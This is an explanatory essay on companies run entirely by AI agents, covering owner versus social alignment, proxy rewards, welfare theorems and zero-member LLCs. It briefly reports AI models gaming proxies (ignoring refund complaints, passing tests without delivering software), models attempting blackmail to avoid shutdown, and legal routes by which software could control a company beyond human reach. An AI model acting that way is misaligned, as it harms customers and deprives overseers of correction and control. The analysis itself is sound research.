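# Companies run entirely by AI agents: whether they can serve human interests, and what competition among them does

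## What a fully automated company is, and whose interests it could serve

In a fully automated company, AI agents do all the work and make all the management decisions. An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as ordering stock, setting prices and writing to suppliers, without waiting for a person to approve each one. The definition leaves open who owns the company and who buys from it. The podcast host Dwarkesh uses nearly the same definition in *What fully automated firms will look like*, describing a company with "all the workers, all the managers as AIs". He presents his account as speculation and gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right.

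The businesses that journalists have described as AI-run still have people in them. Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* describes a café where an agent named Mona supervises stock, hiring and shifts for the startup Andon Labs while human baristas make the coffee. In *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) describes a company whose human founder shared the chief executive role with an agent.

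### Which roles automation removes

People hold five roles in an ordinary company. Workers make and sell the product. Managers decide what the workers do, what to buy and what to charge. Directors appoint the managers and supervise them for the owners, who put up the money, take the profit and can sell the company or close it. Customers pay for the product. In a fully automated company, by definition, AI agents replace the human workers and managers. The directors may or may not be people, and the owners and customers can still be people.

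Dwarkesh expects the change to be greater in management than in labour. Software is easy to copy, so one AI chief executive could fill every middle-management post at Google (he counts 30,000) with copies of itself. The copies would all pursue the company's goals, whereas human employees often pursue their own. Copying could also spread mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that copied agents may make correlated errors, which would not cancel out as the errors of many different people tend to.

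Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom?* that informal norms, the rules people enforce on one another through disapproval, reach a corporation only through the people who act for it. A bookkeeper who refuses to falsify an invoice, for example, is a check on the company that nobody had to design. A fully automated company has no such employees, so any equivalent check has to come from the way developers build the agents or from outside the company.

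It is less clear whether a company with human directors can count as fully automated, because a person can sit on the board and decide nothing. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. Directors who sign whatever the agents draft have only formal authority, so their company is fully automated for this report's purposes. Whether the law would let a company have no human directors is a separate question, though *How to Count AIs* (2026) already sketches an "A-corp" in which one AI agent holds the keys and grants management permissions to others.

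A fully automated company can still have human owners, since owning shares requires no work inside the company, but their position may weaken. Dwarkesh expects AI managers to know everything happening in the company, while shareholders know about as much as they do now, which he puts at "roughly nothing". Shareholders could still replace the management, but they would lose most of their means of judging when to do so.

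A fully automated company can still have human customers, though they may use AI to do their buying. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that shop on a person's behalf. Such an agent will sometimes buy something its user would not have chosen, and prices then reflect the agents' choices instead of what people want. This distortion disappears if each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. It persists if, for example, many agents share a bias towards one marketplace.

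A company run entirely by AI agents can still have human owners and customers, but it need not. Suppose a pension fund owns a chain of bakeries that has no employees and sells bread to households. People receive the profits and eat the bread, and they can influence the company by voting their shares or buying elsewhere. A company that is owned by another automated company, and sells computing power only to automated companies, may have neither connection to people. Whether a company run by AI agents can serve human interests depends first on which of these two it resembles.

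### Serving owners and serving everyone else

Human owners do not guarantee good conduct, because a company can do exactly what its owners want at other people's expense. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, whatever the effect on anyone else. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Similarly, a company can be called aligned with its owners when it does what they want, including what they left unsaid, and aligned with society when its conduct also serves the customers, neighbours and others it affects.

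Suppose a fully automated dye works empties untreated waste water into a river. Treating the water would cost $100,000 a year, and the discharge costs the fishing businesses downstream $300,000 a year. The owners know this and approve, so the company is aligned with its owners, but people as a whole are $200,000 a year worse off than if it treated the water. The loss to the fishing businesses is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. Those businesses hold none of the five roles. They cannot instruct the company, and they are not customers who could stop buying from it, so keeping people as owners and customers does not protect them.

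Korinek and Balwit use a software example to show that whether a system serves its owner depends on what the owner wants. Mark runs a social network and deploys a recommendation system to keep users engaged, and the system increases political polarisation. If the result dismays Mark, the system has failed him because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns of the result and changes nothing, the same system, with the same effects, serves him well but fails society. Better engineering could help in the first case, but in the second the system already does what Mark wants, so the remedy has to come from norms, taxes or law.

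Korinek and Balwit define a system as socially aligned if it respects the rankings of options on which people broadly agree. Where people are divided, the standard does not settle the question. Poisoning a river fails the standard in most places, while opening on Sundays might be a question it leaves open. They use a partial ranking because a society may have no complete one. Theorists have known since Condorcet in the eighteenth century that majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A company can also meet the standard while harming some people. For example, a company that improves its product takes sales from its rivals, and most societies allow this because buyers gain.

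Better owners could in principle close the gap between the two kinds of alignment, because a perfectly altruistic owner would want whatever society wants. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what others want, with no democratic process to correct the mistake, becomes a dictator. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes different forms of ownership, citing research suggesting that worker cooperatives and not-for-profit businesses are more likely than shareholder-owned corporations to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems. That research concerns companies with people in them. A company without workers cannot be a worker cooperative, though non-profit, customer or public ownership would still be possible.

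### What "make a profit" leaves out

Owners who care only about their own returns still have to tell the agents what to do, which is harder than it looks. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing AI with an instruction, quoted by Hadfield and Koh, that begins "Go make $1 million". The instructions were only a little fuller when Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a vending machine in its office. In the lines that Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, the model was told to generate profits from popular products, and was warned about bankruptcy and against very large orders.

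Suppose an owner tells an agent to maximise her shop's bank balance on 31 December. Her instruction does not rule out things she would have objected to if asked. The agent can raise the balance by refusing refunds, keeping sales tax that the shop must by law hand over, and illegally selling alcohol to children. If the shop has staff, it can save money by leaving a faulty freezer door unrepaired, at the expense of their safety. It can also stop restocking in the middle of December and leave the suppliers' bills until the new year, which would produce an excellent balance but leave her with empty shelves and angry creditors in January.

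Economists would call the owner the principal, who delegates a task, and the AI system the agent, who carries it out. A human shop manager is an agent in this sense too. Classical theory is about how to use pay and penalties to align an agent who has his own goals and knows things the principal doesn't. Korinek and Balwit argue that AI raises the more basic question of how to give the agent the right goal to begin with. They identify three ways this can fail: the owner may not have worked out what she wants, she may convey it badly, or the system may fail to turn the goal into suitable actions. In the shop example, the owner's mistake came before the agent had done anything.

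A longer instruction would still be incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's instructions to an incomplete contract, one that does not say what to do in every case that can arise. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody can foresee all of those states. Drafting terms for the foreseeable ones takes time and money, and some of what matters, such as whether an assistant was patient with a confused customer, is hard for a court to verify. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas at $200, due next Tuesday, is incomplete, because neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers will always have to allow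 for them.

Human companies run on incomplete instructions, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how with an example about moving boxes across a room. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A person paid only for moving boxes will walk around the vase, treating this as an unwritten term of her contract, because she expects to lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it, and because she would feel ashamed. In the same way, a shop manager told to "make a profit" understands that this includes giving refunds. Programming the missing terms into the machine one by one would not work, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold medical supplies for badly injured people, the vase matters little, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can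 consult outside sources of norms, as people do.

A language model can know an implied term and still fail to act on it. Current models can explain a shop's ordinary duty to give refunds, but in a simulated vending business Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. So the 2016 example of the robot with the boxes is still relevant, even if language models have since absorbed much of the common sense the robot lacked.

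The shop's bank balance is also a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. She presumably wants a sound business that she can keep or sell. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test that uses the same proxy. An agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, dealing with customers who demand refunds and suppliers who cheat. Its score is the money it holds at the end. A refund lowers that score immediately, while any goodwill the refund creates raises the score only if it leads to sales before the year ends.

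Proxies mislead people as well, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow two examples from economics. Mechanics who are paid for each completed repair have a reason to report faults that don't exist. Teachers who are paid by test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which tests measure poorly. Economists who studied such cases concluded that it can be better to weaken or drop the reward for the measurable task so that the unmeasurable one doesn't suffer. A more radical remedy is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent collects all the returns and has a reason to care about future results. For an AI system, this would mean replacing a reward based on one number with one that reflects the whole business, including bad publicity and lost customers. This brings the agent's interests closer to the owner's, but it doesn't protect people outside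 the company. The owners of the dye works already collect all its returns, but they don't bear the fishing businesses' losses.

An agent may also pursue something that the owner never asked for. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, puts this into a model in which a human owner hands computing capacity *A* to an AI agent. The agent spends an amount *b* on an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software that the test was meant to check, and the rest on useful work. It chooses *b* to maximise

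*m*(*X*) · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π is the firm's profit, which shrinks as *b* grows, and *f*(*b*) is a proxy score that the owner does not value. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it raises the score. *X* is the total that all agents in the economy divert, and a higher *X* raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep given that risk. With a one-in-ten chance of losing half of all output, *m* is 0.95. Each firm's diversion therefore harms its own owner and, by lowering *m*, imposes an externality on every other firm.

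### One company, and many of them

To hold a single fully automated company to its purpose, people would have to get it to do what its owners would want in cases they never foresaw, and stop it from harming other people in the process. The tools for this are instructions, oversight and law, and whether these are enough is an open question.

Competition among many such companies might also be enough on its own to make them serve human interests. Economists use the term market discipline for the pressure that prices, rivals and the risk of losing customers put on a company's conduct. Dwarkesh relies on something similar when he describes profit and loss as the outside measure that keeps a company's internal plans from drifting away from reality. A shop that refuses refunds should lose customers to one that pays them, if customers find out and can switch. The dye works is a harder case because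 its customers lose nothing from the discharge, and a rival that treats its waste water has higher costs.

In Pinter's model, competition has a real but limited effect. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable at the margin, which draws agents back to useful work. The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect, because it lowers the expected return on useful work but not the proxy score. Depending on the balance between these two effects, the economy may have a single outcome or may be able to settle at either low or high diversion. But Pinter's firms still hire people, and in the basic version of his model the wage is the only price that restrains diversion. Fully automated companies pay no wages, so other prices would have to restrain it. This partly happens in a version of the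 model with two industries, where a shortage of one industry's product raises its price and draws that industry's agents back to useful work.

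## Economic theory before AI: when competition ties profit to what buyers want

Economists have long argued that competition can make sellers serve their customers even when the sellers care only about money. Adam Smith gave the argument its best-known form in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker* reproduces the passage in which he writes that we owe our dinner to the tradesmen's "regard to their own interest" and not to their benevolence. Competition turns that interest to the customer's advantage, and the argument for this doesn't depend on the seller being human. If a loaf costs 1 to bake and the only baker in town charges 4, a second baker can take his customers by charging 3.50, and the two will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 1. A baker who switches to bad flour also loses customers, provided they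 can taste the difference.

### The first welfare theorem

In 1951 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu turned Smith's claim into a theorem about competitive equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, at the going prices, every consumer buys the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford, every company chooses the production plan that earns it the most, and supply equals demand for each good. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Levin (2006), in *General Equilibrium*, regards this as formal support for Smith, since people in the model consider only prices and their own interests, and nobody coordinates them.

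The proof is short, and *First Welfare Theorem* (2018), a set of lecture slides, sets it out as a contradiction. Imagine another outcome, possible with the same resources, that Anna prefers and that leaves nobody worse off. Anna's new bundle must cost more than her income at the going prices, because otherwise she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their income, because a person who could get an equally good bundle for less would have spent the difference on something better. Together, then, the new bundles cost more than everyone's income. That income comes from the goods people started with and from the companies' profits, and the companies are already earning as much as they can at these prices. No other production plan could cover the gap. In symbols,

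Σ *p*·*x*′ > *p*·*ω* + Σ *p*·*y* ≥ *p*·*ω* + Σ *p*·*y*′.

Here *p* is the list of prices, *ω* is the goods people start with, and *y* is each company's net output in equilibrium. Consumption and output in the imagined outcome are *x*′ and *y*′. The inequality means that people would consume more than the economy has, so the imagined outcome is impossible.

One step relies on people always wanting a little more of something. If a consumer is equally content with any bundle, the market may leave her with goods that someone else would have enjoyed. This condition is mild, but Levin calls several others "heroic", and those matter more for automated companies.

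### What the theorem requires

Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, meaning none is large enough to move a price by buying or selling more. The only baker in town does not meet this condition. Suppose he can sell 100 loaves a day at 2 or 60 at 4. If each loaf costs him 1 to make, his profit is 100 at the lower price and 180 at the higher one. He therefore bakes 60, and 40 people go without, though they would have paid 2 for a loaf that costs 1 to make. Several bakers could produce the same result by colluding.

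Some industries have trouble supporting many small sellers. The economist Tjalling Koopmans observed in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), that increasing returns to scale, where large producers are more productive than small ones, undermine competition. Software is an obvious example. Suppose each company spends $1 million developing a tutoring agent and then $1 on each lesson. If competition drives the price down to $1, no company can recover its $1 million. The likely result is a few large sellers with some control over the price. Automated companies could often face this problem, because developing an agent costs much more than copying it.

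There must also be a market for everything that people care about. *First Welfare Theorem* includes a numerical case in which one person's consumption harms another, which we can illustrate with firewood and food. Two neighbours share two bundles of firewood and two baskets of food. Each neighbour's enjoyment score is the firewood she burns multiplied by the food she eats, but the first loses a point for every bundle the second burns, because of the smoke. The market settles at one bundle and one basket each, so the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. If the second burned only three-quarters of a bundle and ate one and a third baskets, leaving the rest to the first, she would still score 1 and the first would score 1/12. They miss this improvement because there is no market in which the first can pay the second to burn less. The fishing businesses downstream of the dye works are in the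 same position, since nobody sells them clean water in the river.

Finally, buyers must know what they are getting. The proof treats a purchase as evidence of what the buyer prefers, and a purchase based on ignorance or a mistake is poor evidence. Levin adds that the model does not explain how prices reach equilibrium, so the theorem describes an outcome that competition could produce but does not show that competition produces it.

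### An economy with no human work

Arrow and Debreu had in mind an ordinary economy in which people work. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy in which no human takes part in production or management, and asks whether it would still need competing agents or could run on a central plan. He builds on the work of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with Koopmans.

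That work began in 1937, when engineers from a plywood trust asked Kantorovich how to divide the time of eight peeling machines among five kinds of wood to get as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions (Gardner, 1990, *L. V. Kantorovich*). The problem contained no prices, but Kantorovich found that the best plan implies a value for each product, and that a machine doing the work worth most at those values fits into the best plan for the whole factory. In his Nobel lecture, he said the general aim was for decisions that benefit the whole system to be profitable for the people who make them locally (Kantorovich, 1975, *Mathematics in Economics*).

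McAllester's economy has a stock of natural resources and a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others. Its purpose is to maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by the price at which they buy all of it. Some goods, such as engines, are only inputs, so consumers never set a price for them. In the result that McAllester takes from Kantorovich, a plan is optimal exactly when there are internal prices for these goods at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. For each process *k* in use,

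Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ)(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ) = 0,

and for each idle process the sum is zero or negative. Outₖᵢ and Inₖᵢ are the amounts of good *i* that the process makes and uses up, *p*ᵢ is the price consumers pay for the good, and *λ*ᵢ is its internal price if consumers do not buy it. "Optimal" here means only that no small change to the plan would raise price-weighted consumption.

In a simple example, an economy has 100 units of energy a day. Making a part takes one unit. A taxi ride takes one part and one more unit, so it uses two units in all, and people buy rides for 6 each. A loaf of bread takes one unit, and people buy loaves for 2 each. The economy can produce 50 rides worth 300, 100 loaves worth 200, or a mix worth something in between, so rides are the best use of the energy. One more unit of energy would add half a ride, worth 3, so energy has an internal value of 3 per unit. A part also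 has an internal value of 3, because it takes one unit of energy to make.

| Process | Cost of inputs | Value of output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a part | 3 (one energy) | 3 | 0 |
| Give a ride | 6 (one part, one energy) | 6 | 0 |
| Bake a loaf | 3 (one energy) | 2 | −1 |

These values also prove that no other plan is better, as long as consumers' prices stay at 6 and 2. The day's energy is worth 300 in total, and no process turns its inputs into something worth more than they cost. So no plan can use that energy to produce output worth more than 300, and the 50 rides are worth exactly 300.

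Competing companies could arrive at the same plan without anyone doing this calculation. Suppose everyone bakes bread and energy sells for 2. The first taxi company pays 2 for a part and 2 for energy and sells the ride for 6, making a profit of 2. Other companies copy it and bid up the price of energy to 3, where rides no longer make a profit and bakeries lose money. If people later tired of taxis and the price of a ride fell below 4, bread would again be the better use of energy. Profit here is a temporary reward for putting resources to a use that buyers value more.

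The example keeps consumers' prices fixed, as in the simpler linear version Koopmans describes. In McAllester's version, prices depend on what is for sale, and any good that consumers cannot buy has a consumer price of zero. If the economy baked only bread, rides would have a consumer price of zero, so no small change would appear to raise the value of output. The bread-only plan would pass his test even though rides would be worth 100 more. McAllester acknowledges that bringing a new good to market might improve on a plan that passes. To find such improvements, a real economy depends on somebody guessing what people would pay for a product they have never seen.

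McAllester also writes that Kantorovich generally gets the credit for showing that a free market of competing agents is the most efficient way to produce, but other accounts credit him with less. *Mathematics and Economics of Leonid Kantorovich* (Kutateladze, 2011) treats Kantorovich's 1939 booklet as the birth of linear programming, the method behind the taxi example. But Gardner notes that Kantorovich did not prove the method's central duality theorem, which other mathematicians published in 1951. Koopmans reports that Kantorovich said little about using prices to decentralise decisions. Koopmans himself thought that perfect competition and perfect planning would both be efficient, and that neither exists.

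The mathematics therefore does not favour markets over a planner who can calculate the right prices. The case for competition has to rest on other advantages, such as discovering those prices and giving companies a reason to act on them. Gardner thought markets were still the best way to generate prices, though an imperfect one, partly because a detailed plan for the Soviet economy would have needed hundreds of thousands of prices. But he was writing about the computers of 1990, and a planner with far more computing power might do better.

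Prices cover only the goods on the list, whether a planner or a market finds them. Suppose each ride gives off smoke that does 3 worth of damage to people living beside the road. Subtracting the damage leaves the 50 rides worth 150, less than the 200 worth of bread, but the table doesn't change and the taxis keep running. A charge of 3 per ride would correct this. Taxi companies would keep only 3 from each fare, the price of energy would fall to 2, each ride would lose 1, and the bakeries would break even.

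### Whose wants the prices reflect

McAllester compares purchases to votes on what the economy should produce, and he recognises that rich people get more votes than poor people. Pareto efficiency does not require a more equal distribution. Levin points out that an outcome in which one person has everything can be efficient, because giving anything to anyone else would leave that person with less.

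In the taxi economy, what gets produced depends on who owns the energy. Every company breaks even, so the 300 that consumers spend each day goes to the energy's owners. If one household owns it all, that household has all the income and companies produce what it wants. If 100 people own one unit each, everyone has 3 a day to spend. This would probably change prices too. Hungry people who could previously pay only 2 for a loaf might now pay 4. If rides still sold for 6, a unit of energy would be worth 4, a ride would cost 8 to provide, and the economy would switch from taxis to bread. Each plan is efficient given its distribution of income.

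McAllester sets fairness aside in his model but suggests that prices would be a better guide to human values if all consumers had the same basic income. But as he notes, people's needs also differ with their health, and even with equal incomes, a person who needs expensive medicine would still be outbid.

Economists address this problem with the second welfare theorem. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome it prefers by first redistributing resources and then letting people trade. Levin warns that the redistribution may have to be very large, which limits the theorem's practical use. It might have to be larger still in an economy of fully automated companies, because people would no longer have wages.

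### Hidden quality

Competition can also fail buyers who have plenty of money. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how this happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. For example, half the used cars in a market might be good and half bad. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a bad one $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000, so owners of good cars withdraw. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left and offer no more than $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though each sale would have made the buyer and seller $2,000 better off between them.

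More sellers would not help, because the honest ones cannot prove that they are honest. When companies choose the quality of what they make, competition can make things worse, because a company that saves money on a part customers cannot inspect can undercut a more careful rival. Akerlof therefore included in the cost of dishonesty both the losses of cheated buyers and the loss of honest businesses that dishonest ones drive out.

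Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. These can work for automated companies too, but a brand name gives a company a reason to maintain quality only if it expects to keep selling under that name, and a guarantee is worth little if the company has no assets when the customer claims. AI could also reduce the problem by helping buyers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that shopping agents may search more easily and know more about products than people do, which would intensify competition. These agents would help more with facts they can look up than with defects only the seller knows about.

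Hidden quality is more dangerous when the good is a machine that can build other machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines are mutants that copy themselves too fast, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from sound ones, so prices fail to direct resources to the sound machines. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. The result is theoretical, but the first welfare theorem fails in it because of a problem Akerlof had already found in the market for used cars.

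### Profit from buyers' mistakes

Buyers can have all the facts and still choose badly. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that competitive markets routinely exploit such mistakes. If people have a weakness that no company is yet profiting from, they argued, one will soon enter the market to do so. The company need not be unusually greedy, since a seller who holds back leaves the profit to somebody else.

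An economy might sell two products to people who sleep badly. Earplugs cost 2 to make and give a benefit that buyers correctly value at 4. A herbal pill costs 3 to make and gives a benefit worth 1, but its advertising leads people to expect 7. Competition drives both prices down to cost. A customer expects to gain 2 from the earplugs and 4 from the pill, so she buys the pill and ends up 2 worse off than if she had bought nothing. Every process in use breaks even at prices that reflect what people buy, so this economy could pass McAllester's test.

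Rivals have only a weak reason to correct the mistake. An earplug maker that paid for a campaign against the pill would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every other earplug maker. Buyers correct some errors through experience, and a person who still cannot sleep after a week may stop buying the pill. Experience helps less with products people rarely buy, such as mortgages, and with products whose effects take years to appear.

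Economists usually treat preferences as fixed before trade begins, which hides this problem. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes that assumption explicit when he restates the first welfare theorem for economies with autonomous AI. He does not treat satisfying a want that someone induced in a person as equivalent to satisfying one she formed herself. His version of the theorem therefore holds only if prices or institutions deal with manipulation and with any gap between what an AI agent pursues and what is good for the person it acts for. That condition is hard to meet, because a company whose agents can tailor a message to each customer has better means of inducing wants than the makers of the sleeping pill.

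### Profit within the rules

These failures affect what a company's owners should ask of it. Milton Friedman gave the most famous defence of profit in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that a corporate executive works for the shareholders, who generally want to make as much money as they can. If she spends the company's money on social causes, she is in effect taxing the shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected her to do either. Shareholders who care about a cause can give their own money to it.

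Friedman's defence covered only companies that obey the law and ethical custom and compete openly, without deception or fraud. These conditions rule out hiding a defect, but it is less clear whether they rule out profiting from a buyer's mistake without lying. For the dye works, Friedman would leave the decision to legislators. If the law allows the discharge, then in his view the manager should not spend $100,000 of the owners' money a year on treating the water. The condition about ethical custom is hard to apply to a fully automated company, because it has no employees to bring those customs into their work.

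In their reply, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accepted that managers should serve shareholders but denied that shareholders want only money. People who pay extra for an electric car or free-range eggs may want the companies they own to show similar concern. Friedman's division of labour, in which companies earn the money and shareholders give it away, works if shareholders can do as much good with the money as the company could, but often they can't. One of Hart and Zingales's examples is a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings would probably achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to a gun control campaign. At the dye works, treating the water costs a third as much as the damage downstream, so shareholders who tried to compensate the fishing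 businesses with the money saved by not treating it could cover only a third of the losses.

Hart and Zingales proposed that shareholders vote on such policies. Someone with 1% of the dye works gives up $1,000 a year if it treats its water, and if her vote is decisive, she prevents $300,000 of harm. Many people would vote for treatment on those terms. But a bidder who plans to stop the treatment can offer more for the company, and each small shareholder may sell, reasoning that her few shares will not decide the outcome. Hart and Zingales called the result "amoral drift".

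Owners' votes could in principle guide a fully automated company, since its agents could receive the result as an instruction. But the owners would need to know about the discharge, and they would need to be people, or institutions that pass on people's views. Even then, competition limits what they can do. If every dye works in the market just breaks even, one that spends an extra $100,000 on treating its water makes a loss unless its customers pay more or its owners accept a lower return on their land and capital. A law that makes every dye works treat its water removes that disadvantage. Friedman's case for profit therefore depends on legislators having written good rules, and Hart and Zingales's alternative matters most where they have not.

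## From 2014: companies in law with no people in them

A law that makes dye factories treat their waste water is effective because people at the factories fear the penalty. Owners dislike paying fines, and a manager who orders an illegal discharge can lose her job or go to prison. But Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that ordinary US state statutes already allowed companies with no such people in them.

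The idea of a company without owners dates back at least to 1986, when the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern recalls noticing that automated decisions already had legal effects. A colleague was due a pay rise generated by a bulk computer process, and it was binding even though possibly no human knew the amount. Bayern also noticed that business law had become flexible enough for a company to operate without human members.

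His 2014 example was a network of vending machines. Software that holds bitcoins can arrange for someone to stock a machine, then check that the work has been done and pay them, without a bank account. But it can own the machines or sue a supplier only by acting through a legal person.

### How software comes to control a company

A legal person is anyone or anything that can make contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Software is not a legal person, but a limited liability company (LLC) is. An LLC's owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement.

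In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) divides his method into four steps. Suppose Ruth has some vending machines and a program that can run them.

1. Ruth files the paperwork to create an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as the program decides.
3. She transfers the machines and her rights in the program to the company.
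4. She withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

Bayern (2016) explains in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to a program's output. If the program outputs an order for 500 cans at 40 cents each, the operating agreement makes this the company's decision, and the company owes the supplier $200. This does not make the program a legal person, and the program need not be very intelligent. A company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, so Ruth could arrange in advance for a lawyer to defend the company.

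### Whether the company survives its founder's exit

Scholz (2018) sees only a weak case in current contract law for enforcing contracts that algorithms make. By similar reasoning, an operating agreement to do whatever a program decides might be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that Ruth could make hers as definite as necessary.

Ruth's withdrawal is more controversial. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can change. The act lists the rules that no agreement can waive, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Ruth's agreement could therefore let the company continue indefinitely without members.

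The lawyer Matthew Scherer answered that a company without members is not an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replied that this definition does not determine when an LLC dissolves, and that another section of the same statute describes cases in which a company without members survives. Virginia even allows people to form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding some. Such provisions allow for "shelf" companies, which people create in advance and keep until they need them. The provisions show that a company can exist without members for a while, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so permanently.

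Bayern also proposes methods that don't depend on this point. In one, Ruth creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws from both. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on companies without members but accepts that this arrangement would work.

Alternatively, the company could have human members who cannot interfere. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each receive a small payment to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 of them have promised always to vote no, any proposal gets at most 980 votes and fails.

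Scherer argues more broadly that courts would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern responds with the example of a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. By the time the neighbours find out and sue, the house is worth $390,000. Bayern asks what a court would achieve by dissolving the company, whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money, and what wrong the neighbours have suffered.

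This is a good reason for courts to leave completed sales alone, but a court could do that and still order the company to stop trading. Bayern notes that even a dissolved company continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years, and that an algorithm might control it during that time.

Even if Scherer is right about most states, Bayern needs to be right about only one, because US courts generally judge a company's internal governance by the law of the state where it is registered (the internal affairs doctrine). Ruth could register her company in the most permissive state and sell drinks in the others.

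### LoPucki's warning about crime

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, agreed that software could control a company but thought the consequences could be disastrous. He used the term "algorithmic entity" for a company or other legal entity in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. He expected such entities to be most successful in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies that people control.

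A company gives criminal software an identity. Ransomware can collect bitcoins without an identity, but it needs one to rent an office or open a bank account. It could pretend to be a person, but that would be fraud, and the pretense might fail as soon as somebody asked to meet. A company can lawfully send a different hired representative to each meeting.

Bayern had argued that software could already do as much with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that almost any human accomplice would refuse some things, and that police can arrest an accomplice. Algorithmic entities would lack sympathy unless someone programmed it into them, would not fear prison, and could copy themselves quickly.

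Whether these companies would lack sympathy depends on their software. Developers now train AI models to refuse many criminal requests, but *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which models tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. A founder who wants a criminal company can also look for a model without that training.

The argument about deterrence is weaker than it first appears, because most laws target the means a company uses. LoPucki writes that nobody can deter such an entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them". If the goal of Ruth's program is to make money and it predicts that the fines for selling stolen drinks will exceed the profit, it has a reason not to sell them. Fines work less well on a company whose purpose is to cause harm, or one with no assets to lose.

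LoPucki gives the example of an algorithmic entity with copies in ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning such entities. On average, one copy would survive. But if the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction allows the entity is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so about one time in three no copy survives. Governments often follow each other's example, which would further lower the chance that any copy survives. Copying the software also wouldn't copy the company's assets, such as vending machines, so the copies would have to share them.

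### Why one state's ban might not work

LoPucki thought it would be virtually impossible for any government to control these entities. A business can register in one place and operate almost anywhere else, while the place of registration still determines its internal rules. Governments earn fees from registrations, and in 2005 these fees provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose fees to other states, and companies registered there could still do business in the state with the ban.

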